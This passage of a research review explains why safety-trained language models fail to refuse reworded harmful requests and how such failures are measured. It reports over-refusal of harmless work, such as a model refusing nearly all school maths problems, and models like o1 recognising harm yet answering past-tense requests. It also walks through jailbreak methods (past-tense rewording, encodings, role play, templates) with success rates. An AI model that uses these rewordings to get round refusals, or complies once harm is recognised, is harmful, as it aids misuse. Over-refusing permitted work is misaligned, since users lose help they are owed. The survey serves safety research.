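# Why preference-tuned models fail to refuse unfamiliar harmful inputs, and what image mixup shows about their uncertainty

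## Preference tuning, refusals and inputs outside the training data

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which developers train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. This task doesn't teach the model to refuse requests. Developers therefore add safety alignment, which is training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Much of this training uses preference tuning, in which people (or another model) judge which of two or more answers is better, and the model is trained to favor the better ones.

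This process produces inconsistent refusals. A model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another, or refuse it in text and answer it when part of it is given as an image. A jailbreak is an input that leads a safety-trained model to give a harmful answer it was trained to refuse. The model may fail at intent recognition, meaning that it no longer recognizes the request as harmful, or it may recognize the harm and still answer. Which of these happens depends on what the model learned in training, and the training objectives leave much of that unspecified.

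### From a pretrained model to one that refuses

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate answers that hired contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 other prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers scored higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

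The reward model learns from comparisons. If it gives the preferred answer a score of $r_w$ and the other answer $r_l$, it predicts that a person will choose the preferred one with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the predictions to the recorded choices as closely as possible.

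The final stage then maximises the following quantity, in the notation that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use for it:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is an answer. The term $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives that answer to that prompt, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score from the reward model, whose weights are $\phi$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model after the supervised stage, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the answer probabilities of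 the model in training have drifted from those of the reference model (zero means no drift). The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Without that penalty, optimisation would push the model towards strange answers for which the reward model's scores are no longer accurate.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal with less machinery. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

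$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor and depends only on the prompt. A comparison between two answers to the same prompt involves only the difference of their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The developer can then skip the separate reward model and minimise a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_w-\beta\log\rho_l\big)\big],\qquad \rho_w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)},\quad \rho_l=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

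The average is over the collection $\mathcal{D}$, which now holds comparisons, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$. The ratios $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the factors by which training has changed the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred answers. The other symbols mean the same as before. When training starts, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and each comparison contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the contribution falls to about 0.63.

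Neither formula has a term for harm. A model learns to refuse from training data in which the prompt is a harmful request and the preferred answer declines it. Ouyang and colleagues did not train InstructGPT to refuse in this way, because they prioritized helpfulness during training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and left the harder choice of when to refuse to later work. Refusal training pairs harmful requests with short refusals as the desired answers. It can use preferences or train the model to imitate the refusals. For imitation, the loss is a weighted sum, with weight $\alpha$ on harmful requests paired with refusals and $1-\alpha$ on harmless requests paired with ordinary answers.

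### What an average over training prompts leaves undetermined

Both formulas average over $\mathcal{D}$. Two models that give identical answer probabilities for every prompt in $\mathcal{D}$ therefore get the same score, even if they behave differently on all other prompts, and the score provides no basis for choosing between them. The drift penalty does not separate them either, because it compares the new model with the old one only on the training prompts. A model's behavior on other prompts depends on which features of the training examples it learned to rely on.

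Suppose a developer wants a book-club assistant to decline requests to reveal how a novel turns out, which stand in here for harmful requests. In the training data, every such request is put plainly and contains the word "ending", and no other request contains it. The assistant could learn to decline whenever the word appears, or whenever the person wants to know how the story turns out.

| Request | In the training data | Wording rule | Intent rule |
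|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me the ending of this novel." | yes | declines | declines |
| "Recommend a novel set in Lisbon." | yes | answers | answers |
| "Who is still alive on the last page?" | no | answers | declines |
| "What rhymes with 'ending'?" | no | declines | answers |

Both rules have zero training error. But a model that follows the wording rule gives the plot away to anyone who asks about the last page, and it refuses to help with a rhyme. Another thousand training requests that contain the word would not distinguish the two rules, while a handful of questions about last pages would. Theory can put an upper bound on the error for inputs that differ from the training data, but a developer cannot use that bound to determine which rule the model has learned.

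Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found direct evidence that refusal training produces something similar. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful training requests while keeping as much of the remaining wording as possible, then checked that GPT-4o would answer the edited requests. A Llama 3 model without safety training refused 3.63% of them. After training on only harmful requests and refusals, it refused all of them. When harmless examples made up four-fifths of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71.37%, though the rate fell to 45.38% for paraphrases furthest from the original text. The refusals therefore depended at least partly on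 how close a request was to the training wording.

Xue and colleagues also found that a model trained with about 22,000 general instructions as the harmless half of its data refused 95.75% of the problems in GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The untrained version had refused none. Replacing the 22,000 instructions with 248 harmless examples built from the cleaned-up requests cut refusals to 0.99%. Coverage, the range of topics, wordings, formats and image types in the safety data, evidently mattered more here than the number of examples. The model still refused 56% of one set of harmless questions, however, and its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose on every benchmark in the test, in one case from 1.36% to 7.95%.

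These findings concern over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests. The very low compliance before the fix is not evidence that the model recognizes harmful intent, because a model that refuses nearly every arithmetic problem will also refuse harmful requests in almost any wording. Testing whether a model misses harmful intent requires the reverse experiment, which keeps the harm constant and varies the wording.

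Tuned behaviour sometimes generalises beyond the training data, even if the toy case suggests otherwise. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. How far tuned behaviour generalises may depend on the method. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) tested DPO under controlled shifts, for example from summaries of Reddit posts in training to summaries of news articles in testing. The reward implicit in a DPO-trained model consistently did worse on the new material than a separately trained reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also lists poor generalisation outside the training distribution as a key limitation of the method. The controlled tests used summarisation and chat data, so it is a guess whether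 their results apply to refusals. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, considered it unsettled whether DPO or reinforcement learning gives safer models.

### Unfamiliar to which training set?

An out-of-distribution input is unlike those in a particular training set. A safety-trained model has at least two such sets, its pretraining text and its safety data. Pretraining text is vast and varied, while safety datasets are small and costly to make. A request in an obscure format may therefore resemble some of the pretraining text but none of the safety data.

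*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two explanations of jailbreaks. One is mismatched generalisation, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not reach. The clearest evidence came from rewriting 32 harmful requests in a standard text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker of two OpenAI models, mostly could not read the encoded text. Its outcomes were unclear 91% of the time, and it also failed on a harmless control request. GPT-4 could read the encoding, and in the most effective version of the test it gave harmful answers to 11 of the 32 requests, compared with one when the requests were in plain text. It refused the other 21, so its safety training carried over to encoded text to a fair extent, but less than its reading ability did.

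An input that is unfamiliar even to pretraining therefore poses little danger, since the model cannot act on a request it cannot decode. The risk lies in inputs that the model can handle but the safety data leave out, and the authors expected this set to grow as models became more capable. They argued that scale alone would not solve the problem and called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that cannot decode an encoding cannot flag what is written in it.

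Their other explanation is competing objectives, which does not depend on the input being unfamiliar. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a request can be written so that refusing conflicts with one of the first two aims. In one test, Wei and colleagues added instructions that made the usual refusals hard to give, and GPT-4 complied with a quarter of the harmful requests. When they reversed those instructions, it complied with none. They traced the problem to the training objective. The penalty for drift in the first formula above keeps the model near a starting point that had no particular tendency to refuse, so safety competes with that penalty throughout training.

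Their results for Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model of the same period, show that training protected against the attacks it covered but not against related ones. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained the model against harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed. The model also refused a harmless control request written as role play. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attack methods succeeded.

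All these figures come from 2023 models and are weak evidence about current ones. The explanations were also hypotheses at the time. Wei and colleagues had no access to the safety data of GPT-4 or Claude, so they could confirm their account only indirectly. The same problem still applies to any claim that an input lies outside a commercial model's safety data. Mismatched generalisation also leaves open whether a model that answers an encoded request failed to detect the harm or detected it without that triggering a refusal. Counting harmful answers doesn't distinguish the two cases.

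Peláez-González and colleagues refined the scheme in 2025. They treat all the text a model could produce as a space in which each answer has one score for helpfulness and another for harmfulness. Mismatched generalisation occurs in the parts of this space that the preference data do not cover, and competing objectives arise where helpful and harmful answers overlap. They add a third category, lack of robustness, for regions where the safety data contain some harmful examples, but too few to keep the model's behaviour stable when someone alters the input slightly. A fourth category covers attacks that combine several weaknesses. They also divide mismatched generalisation into two types. In the input type, the request falls outside the safety data, and developers can screen either requests or answers. In the output type, the request may be familiar, but the attacker interferes with how the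 model generates its answer. Developers can largely prevent this by not offering that kind of control.

The distinction between no coverage and thin coverage is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because it requires counting examples in a dataset that outsiders usually cannot see. Outsiders could therefore classify the same altered request either way.

### How a picture reaches the language model

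A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model so that it can answer questions about pictures. In a common design, the encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each into a vector (a list of numbers). A small connecting network converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence and produces its answer token by token, as it would for text alone.

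Harmful content can therefore enter as patch vectors that match no word in a text-only safety dataset, even though the language model can extract the same meaning from them. Peláez-González and colleagues expect this gap in coverage to grow with every new kind of input, because developers can scrape more pretraining data from the web, while alignment data has to be made by hand and tends to lag behind. They argue for this but do not measure it. They class images far from the alignment data under mismatched generalisation. Unlike words, pixels vary continuously, which makes it easier to search for small changes that alter a model's behaviour. A failure on an altered picture might therefore reflect a lack of robustness as much as a lack of coverage.

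### How researchers count a success

Nearly all studies of these failures report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge rates the answer unsafe. The judge is often another language model. Wei and colleagues instead labelled every answer by hand, and Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the rate depends on which requests researchers choose and how many tries they allow for each. The rate counts requests, not tries, so more tries can raise it. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request 1% of the time, 392 tries will produce at least one harmful answer with probability $1-0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. They picked 392 because one published comparison had allowed its own method that many tries and a rival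 method only one. In one widely used set of requests, they judged that only one of ten "harmful" requests about political activity clearly broke the policy it was meant to break.

Errors by the judge add a bias that is easy to write down. Let $\alpha$ now stand for the true success rate, TPR for the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The reported rate will on average be

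$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and a judge scores each with 80% accuracy, yet the reported rates are 0.46 and 0.6. This happens if, for instance, the judge flags 76% of unsafe answers and 16% of safe ones for one system, and 90% and 30% for the other.

Studies differ on how reliable automatic judges are. *SARSteer* (2025), which studies a defence for models that take audio, compared its automatic judge with human labels on 500 answers and found 90.8% agreement. Of the 46 disagreements, 43 were safe answers that the judge had labelled unsafe, so the reported rates of unsafe answers were probably too high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers from four open-weight models under attack and found that automatic judges performed close to chance.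 One judge's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, was between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is guessing. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* gave its human raters only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which are easy to classify and make up most of an ordinary evaluation, so its figures describe accuracy on hard cases rather than overall accuracy. Agreement among judges doesn't guarantee that they are right, since the judges in that study were almost unanimously wrong on some requests. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that the verdicts of different judges correlated only moderately, and gave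 this as a reason to report results under several judges.

The formula also helps in judging which results to trust. If none of a model's answers were actually harmful, the reported rate would equal the judge's false-alarm rate, so a reported 60% could be entirely error only if the judge flagged 60% of safe answers. Gaps of about ten points between two models are much less trustworthy, because the worked example above produces a fourteen-point gap between equally safe systems.

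## Refusals and the past tense

Changing the tense of a harmful request keeps its subject the same, so it is a simple way to test whether models refuse based on intent or wording. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) took 100 harmful requests in ten categories from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and had a language model rewrite each one as a question about the past. The same change would turn the harmless request "Write a guide to baking sourdough" into "How did people bake sourdough in the 2010s?" They counted an attack as successful if any of up to 20 rewordings of a request drew an unsafe answer.

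They tested eight chat models, then added o1-mini and o1-preview, two OpenAI models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. GPT-4 was the main judge. Llama-3 70B was a second, stricter judge, instructed to call an answer unsafe only if it gave specific harmful details. A third judge used fixed rules. The table gives success rates as percentages of the 100 requests.

| Model | Plain request | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, stricter judge |
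|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 | 47 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 | 51 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 39 | 41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 42 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 | 65 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 | 56 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 45 | 50 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 | 50 |

Llama-3 8B did best, but it was the only model run with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) written to encourage refusals. R2D2, a research model, had been trained against one automated attack, which appends optimised strings of text to a request. That training evidently did little to make it refuse past-tense questions. GPT-4o likewise resisted optimised strings, which succeeded on 1% of requests, compared with 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to the stricter judge. Yet GPT-4o did worse than GPT-3.5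 Turbo on past-tense questions.

The 88% for GPT-4o probably overstates the failure. Each request gets twenty tries, and a single false alarm from the judge counts as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, independently each time, it will record a false success for $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, of requests whose twenty answers are all safe. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the study's judging method on 330 hand-labelled answers to various attacks, with GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4. Only 40% of the answers the judge flagged fully met the harmful request, and it wrongly flagged about a third of the answers that did not fully meet it. These were hard cases, because the researchers had already removed plain refusals.

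Repeating a request unchanged can also get past a refusal. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sampled 100 answers to each request and got at least one success for half of the requests, as scored by an automatic judge with strict instructions. The fairest comparison for GPT-4o is therefore on the first try, when past-tense questions succeeded 57% of the time and plain requests 1%. That gap is too wide for judge error to explain, so the effect is real, though its size is uncertain.

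### Adding past-tense refusals to the training data

If the problem is that the safety data lacked past-tense requests, adding some should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They mixed in ordinary conversations to limit over-refusal. Every mix contained 394 refusals, so those with a larger share of refusals had fewer ordinary conversations. The conversation counts below are calculated from these shares.

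| Refusals in the mix | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | none | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 61% |

The success rate of past-tense requests fell to zero or close to it once refusals made up 5% of the mix. Over-refusal, measured on 100 harmless requests on topics close to the harmful ones, rose steeply over the same range. The 2% mix arguably gave the best trade-off. Past-tense requests succeeded about as often as they did with Llama-3 8B (24% against 27%), with a third of the over-refusal (6% against 19%). The authors thought more data could improve the trade-off further.

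The fine-tuned model refused past-tense requests on subjects absent from its 394 examples, so it had learned more than a list of topics. But the same rewriting method produced the training and test questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fine-tuning also works against the future tense or any other rewording. A developer who relies on this kind of fine-tuning has to anticipate each gap. The experiment also didn't include harmless questions about the past. A model that had learned to refuse any "How did people…" question on a sensitive subject would score perfectly on the attack test, but it would also refuse a historian's legitimate questions.

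### Why refusals carry over to other languages

The failure is surprising partly because preference tuning does generalise across languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite work by Dang and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from human feedback carried over from English to other languages. They also cite a 2024 study by Li, Yong and Bach, which they read as showing the same for refusals. That study's title, *Preference tuning for toxicity mitigation generalizes across languages*, suggests a narrower result, since making a model's text less abusive is a different task from declining a request.

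Later evidence on refusals themselves mostly supports them. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five models 370 harmful requests in English and in Chinese translation. The rate of unsafe answers rose clearly only for GPT-4o mini, from 7.6% to 13.5%. It barely changed for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and fell from 14.9% to 7.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But these averages obscure some failures. Across Chinese and three other rewordings, 5% to 13% of requests answered safely in plain English got an unsafe answer in at least one form. Repeating the plain wording five times produced no new failures in the two models they checked, so the rewording was responsible.

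Refusals are harder to measure in languages with little training text. The three open-weight models that Nguyen and colleagues tested seemed to fail almost completely in such languages when the judge only searched for keywords, with attacks succeeding 96.0% of the time. Under the stricter judge, the rate was 2.7%. A list of stock refusal phrases can easily miss a refusal in another language or count a garbled answer as a success, so early reports of very high failure rates in these languages need to be checked for which judge they used.

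Andriushchenko and Flammarion also say that safety training generalises to some encodings. In Wei and colleagues' test, GPT-4 refused 21 of 32 encoded requests, which fits that claim. But a low attack success rate on encoded text doesn't necessarily mean the model refused, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) cautions that its own low rates for encodings may not reflect refusal.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain why refusals carry over between languages better than between tenses in terms of the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. They cite work by Wendler and colleagues arguing that models trained mostly on English map other languages onto representations close to the English ones. A refusal learned in English would then apply to the same request in French. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the past and present tenses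 must have distinct representations, so a refusal learned for one need not apply to the other.

They offer this as a hypothesis and did not measure any representations. It is too broad as stated, because a model must keep track of the language it is reading in order to reply in that language, just as it must keep track of tense, so some difference exists in both cases. The explanation depends on whether the particular features that trigger a refusal are shared.

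Researchers have looked for those features across languages, though the tests below do not cover tense. A refusal direction is a pattern in a model's activations that researchers can strengthen to make the model refuse more, or remove to make it refuse less. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) claims that a direction found in one language works in others where the model is already well aligned. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to the tests on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. Directions from languages with at least partial safety alignment transferred broadly, while those from strongly misaligned languages did not work reliably in any language. Shared representations may therefore help explain why refusals carry over between languages, but she also found that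 two directions could be geometrically similar without transferring equally well.

### Gap in coverage or apparent history?

Alternatively, a model may answer a harmful question about the past because it treats the question as legitimate history, which people have good reasons to ask about. It would then have handled the tense correctly but misjudged the harm. This explanation doesn't require a gap in the safety data.

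If any unfamiliar tense defeated refusals, future-tense requests should work about as well as past-tense ones, unless the safety data covered one tense better. With GPT-4 as the judge, the past tense defeated refusals more often in all ten models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet (53% against 5%). With the other two judges, the order reversed for R2D2. Andriushchenko and Flammarion give two possible reasons for the general pattern. The safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about the future as more dangerous and those about the past as more benign. Choosing between these would require counting tenses in safety data that the developers have not released. The paper's appendix also prints the past-tense rewriting instructions under the future-tense caption, so readers cannot check from the paper how the future-tense questions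 were produced.

The history reading cannot be the full explanation, because future-tense questions, which are clearly not about history, still succeeded on 61% of requests with GPT-4o. Both rewordings also changed more than the tense. They turned commands into questions, often about what people in general do, and the study didn't test the same questions in the present tense. Zhou and colleagues provide a partial control. When they rewrote requests as indirect or hypothetical questions, the rate of unsafe answers rose only from 5.4% to 6.2% for GPT-4o and fell from 18.9% to 6.8% for DeepSeek-V3. They used different requests, a different judge and only one attempt per request, but their result makes it unlikely that question form alone explains a first-try success rate of 57%.

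The most direct evidence for the history reading comes from o1. In successful attacks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that the summary of o1's reasoning often described the request as possibly harmful, then justified answering because the reference was historical. o1 seems to have recognized the harmful intent but accepted a poor reason to answer. They didn't count how often this happened, and a summary of a model's reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. OpenAI's input filter for o1 had a similar weakness. It blocked 78% of plain requests on average and 27% of past-tense ones.

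Some apparent failures to refuse may not be failures. Huang and colleagues found that several attacks that restate a request scored far lower under their judging method than in the original reports, because the restatement had changed the request so much that the answer no longer met the original aim. A past-tense question can similarly elicit a genuine historical account. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw something similar in o1, which sometimes gave general information about how to write an article when the original request was for the article itself.

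Interpretability work suggests how to separate these readings. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that three open models encode whether a request is harmful at the end of the user's text, and whether they will refuse at the formatting markers that follow it. Without those markers, Llama 3 8B refused 59% of harmful requests, down from 96%. A model can therefore encode a request as harmful without refusing it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that after alarming words were removed from harmful requests, a Qwen model still refused 100% of them, with an internal harm score of 0.98. This counts against the idea that models merely react to alarming words, which was Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation for lower past-tense success on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. However, the result comes from a single model with 1.5 billion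 parameters.

The same measurement could be made on past-tense requests. A harm score that stayed high would mean the model recognised the intent but did not refuse, while a drop would point to a misjudgement. The fine-tuning repair can't settle this, because training on past-tense refusals would correct either fault. The two explanations are also compatible. Pretraining text is full of innocent questions about the past, and if the safety data contain no harmful ones, training would favour treating the past tense as a sign of a safe request. On the present evidence, that combination seems the most likely cause.

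### Newer models

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, reran the past-tense test on GPT-4o with requests from the same source and got a success rate of 83.9%, close to the original 88%. They then ran it and 29 other attacks on ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from 2025, with a different set of requests and GPT-4o as the judge. On GPT-5.1, the five attacks that try many independent variants, including past-tense rewording, averaged 50.9%. Two of the others reached 94% and 90%, so the remaining three averaged about 23%, and past-tense rewording could have reached at most about 70%. Across all ten models, the three attacks that work by rewording averaged 39.3%, the lowest rate for any type of attack.

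Huang and colleagues tested 11 attacks, including the past tense, on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports that past-tense wording still gets harmful pictures from three image generators and works better than the future tense, although the paper's abstract and results table give different rates.

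Evidence on Anthropic's 2026 models is indirect. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports about 50,000 attempts per model with fixed methods of disguising a request, of which 0.17% succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. These rates are per attempt, and they would be higher if the study counted a request as successful when any attempt at it worked, as the past-tense study did. Single attempts at persuasion succeeded more often on Opus 4.8, at 3.00%, and the rate reached 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1. Developers can add fixed disguises to safety data in bulk, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did with tense, so the low rates are consistent with broader coverage in that data. They do not show how these models handle a plain question about the past.

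## Refusal training and reasoning training compared on Llama 3.1

Outsiders cannot see OpenAI's safety data, so they can only guess whether past-tense questions were out-of-distribution inputs for GPT-4o. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, avoided this problem by doing the safety training themselves. They started from pretrained Llama 3.1 models, which had no safety training, and chose the harmful requests and refusals to train them on. They asked whether a refusal-trained model lacks the ability to handle unfamiliar attacks, or already knows enough to refuse them but fails to use that knowledge. The conference version, from later in 2025, is titled *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*.

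### Training on known safety data

The main model had 8 billion parameters, and a second had 70 billion. The smaller training set had 800 harmful requests paired with refusals and 2,500 helpful requests paired with ordinary answers. The larger set had 5,000 harmful and 30,000 helpful requests. GPT-4o wrote the answers in both. The models learned by imitating these answers, not by preference tuning, so the results apply directly to refusal training and only by analogy to reinforcement learning from human feedback or DPO.

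The familiar test consisted of 200 plain harmful requests from two public sets. There were also four unfamiliar tests:

- 200 requests inside jailbreak templates that were popular online
- 200 requests inside a role play about a pretended cipher
- 100 past-tense questions, following Andriushchenko and Flammarion
- 50 requests with a persuasive framing

The judge was Llama Guard 3, an open model that labels answers safe or unsafe. It received each answer with the original plain request, rather than the disguised version that might mislead the model being tested.

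After training on the larger set, the 8B model gave unsafe answers to 3.5% of the plain requests. Its rate of unsafe answers averaged 61.4% across the four unfamiliar tests, ranging from 45.5% for the templates to 92.0% for persuasion. (The averages here and below are calculated from the separate test results.) Even the smaller set reduced the rate on plain requests to 7.5%, so a few hundred examples are evidently enough to teach a model to refuse harmful requests that look like the examples.

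More data of the same kind did not reliably reduce failures on the other requests. When the number of harmful examples increased from 800 to 5,000, the average attack success rate on unfamiliar requests rose from 57.9% to 61.4% for the 8B model and fell from 76.6% to 69.1% for the 70B model. In both models, past-tense questions succeeded less often and the jailbreak templates succeeded more often. Wang and colleagues write that the larger set helped particularly with past-tense questions and persuasion, but in these single-answer results the 8B model's rate on persuasion rose from 84% to 92%, or by four requests out of 50. The share of harmful requests in the data also fell, from 24% to 14%, so the comparison mixes the effect of more harmful examples with the effect of their smaller share.

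The 70B model did worse than the 8B model on the templates and much worse on the pretended cipher (94.5% against 58.0%). This fits mismatched generalisation, since the larger model can probably follow an elaborate role play better. But the comparison doesn't isolate model size, because Wang and colleagues updated all the weights of the 8B model and trained the 70B model with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights.

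### Keeping the safest of 128 answers

All these rates come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same answer to a request every time. A model can also draw each token at random according to its probabilities, so that its answers vary. Wang and colleagues drew up to 128 answers to each request and kept the safest, a method called best-of-N sampling. An attack then succeeds only if every answer is unsafe. In the past-tense study, by contrast, an attack succeeded if at least one of twenty answers was unsafe.

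The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for the two refusal-trained models after training on the larger set.

| Test | 8B, greedy | 8B, best of 8 | 8B, best of 64 | 70B, greedy | 70B, best of 8 | 70B, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak templates | 45.5 | 20.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| Pretended cipher | 58.0 | 34.0 | 16.5 | 94.5 | 71.0 | 35.0 |
| Past tense | 50.0 | 32.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
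| Persuasion | 92.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 | 72.0 | 48.0 | 14.0 |
| Average | 61.4 | 37.6 | 18.4 | 69.1 | 46.3 | 19.8 |

Wang and colleagues report that 128 samples reduced attack success on the 8B model by 60% on average. They do not say whether the fall is relative or in percentage points, but it is almost certainly relative. Past-tense questions initially succeeded only 50% of the time, so their success rate could not have fallen by 60 points. A 60-point fall in the average would leave it at 1.4%, which is unlikely because it was still 18.4% after 64 samples. The relative fall in the table is about 70% for both models, so the 60% figure probably averages over other training set-ups as well.

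They conclude that the model has enough latent knowledge about safety but that refusal training fails to bring it out consistently. The first half of that claim needs care because the test can make an unsafe model look safe. If a model answers a request safely with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance that all $N$ answers are unsafe is $(1-p)^N$. With $p$ at 2% and $N$ at 128, this is about 7.5%, so a model that gives a harmful answer 98 times out of 100 would look well defended.

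The experiment shows that the model gives safe answers some probability, but not that it would choose them. Llama Guard, a separate model trained to identify safe answers, made the choice. Picking out the one safe answer among 128 requires the same judgement that the experiment is supposed to demonstrate in the model.

The model could also refuse occasionally without recognizing harm. If it has learned to open some answers with an apology, it might sometimes do so for any odd-looking prompt. A control experiment could put harmless requests into the same templates and count how often the model refuses them over 128 tries. If it refused them just as often, the fall in attack success would have little to do with knowledge about safety.

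Judge errors matter here too, but in the opposite direction from the past-tense study, because a request counts as defended if the judge wrongly passes even one unsafe answer. If the judge misses 5% of unsafe answers, independently each time, eight tries would cut an average of 61.4% to about 41% even if the model never gave a safe answer to those requests. The measured average was 37.6%. With 64 tries, the same error rate would cut the average to about 2%, but the measured average was 18.4%, so the judge's real errors must be rarer or tend to recur on the same requests. People would have to read the sampled answers to find out how much of the improvement is real.

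### A bound on the error for unfamiliar inputs

To explain why refusal training transfers badly, Wang and colleagues turn to domain adaptation, the branch of machine learning theory about models that learn from one kind of data and then face another. They use an informal version of a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2006:

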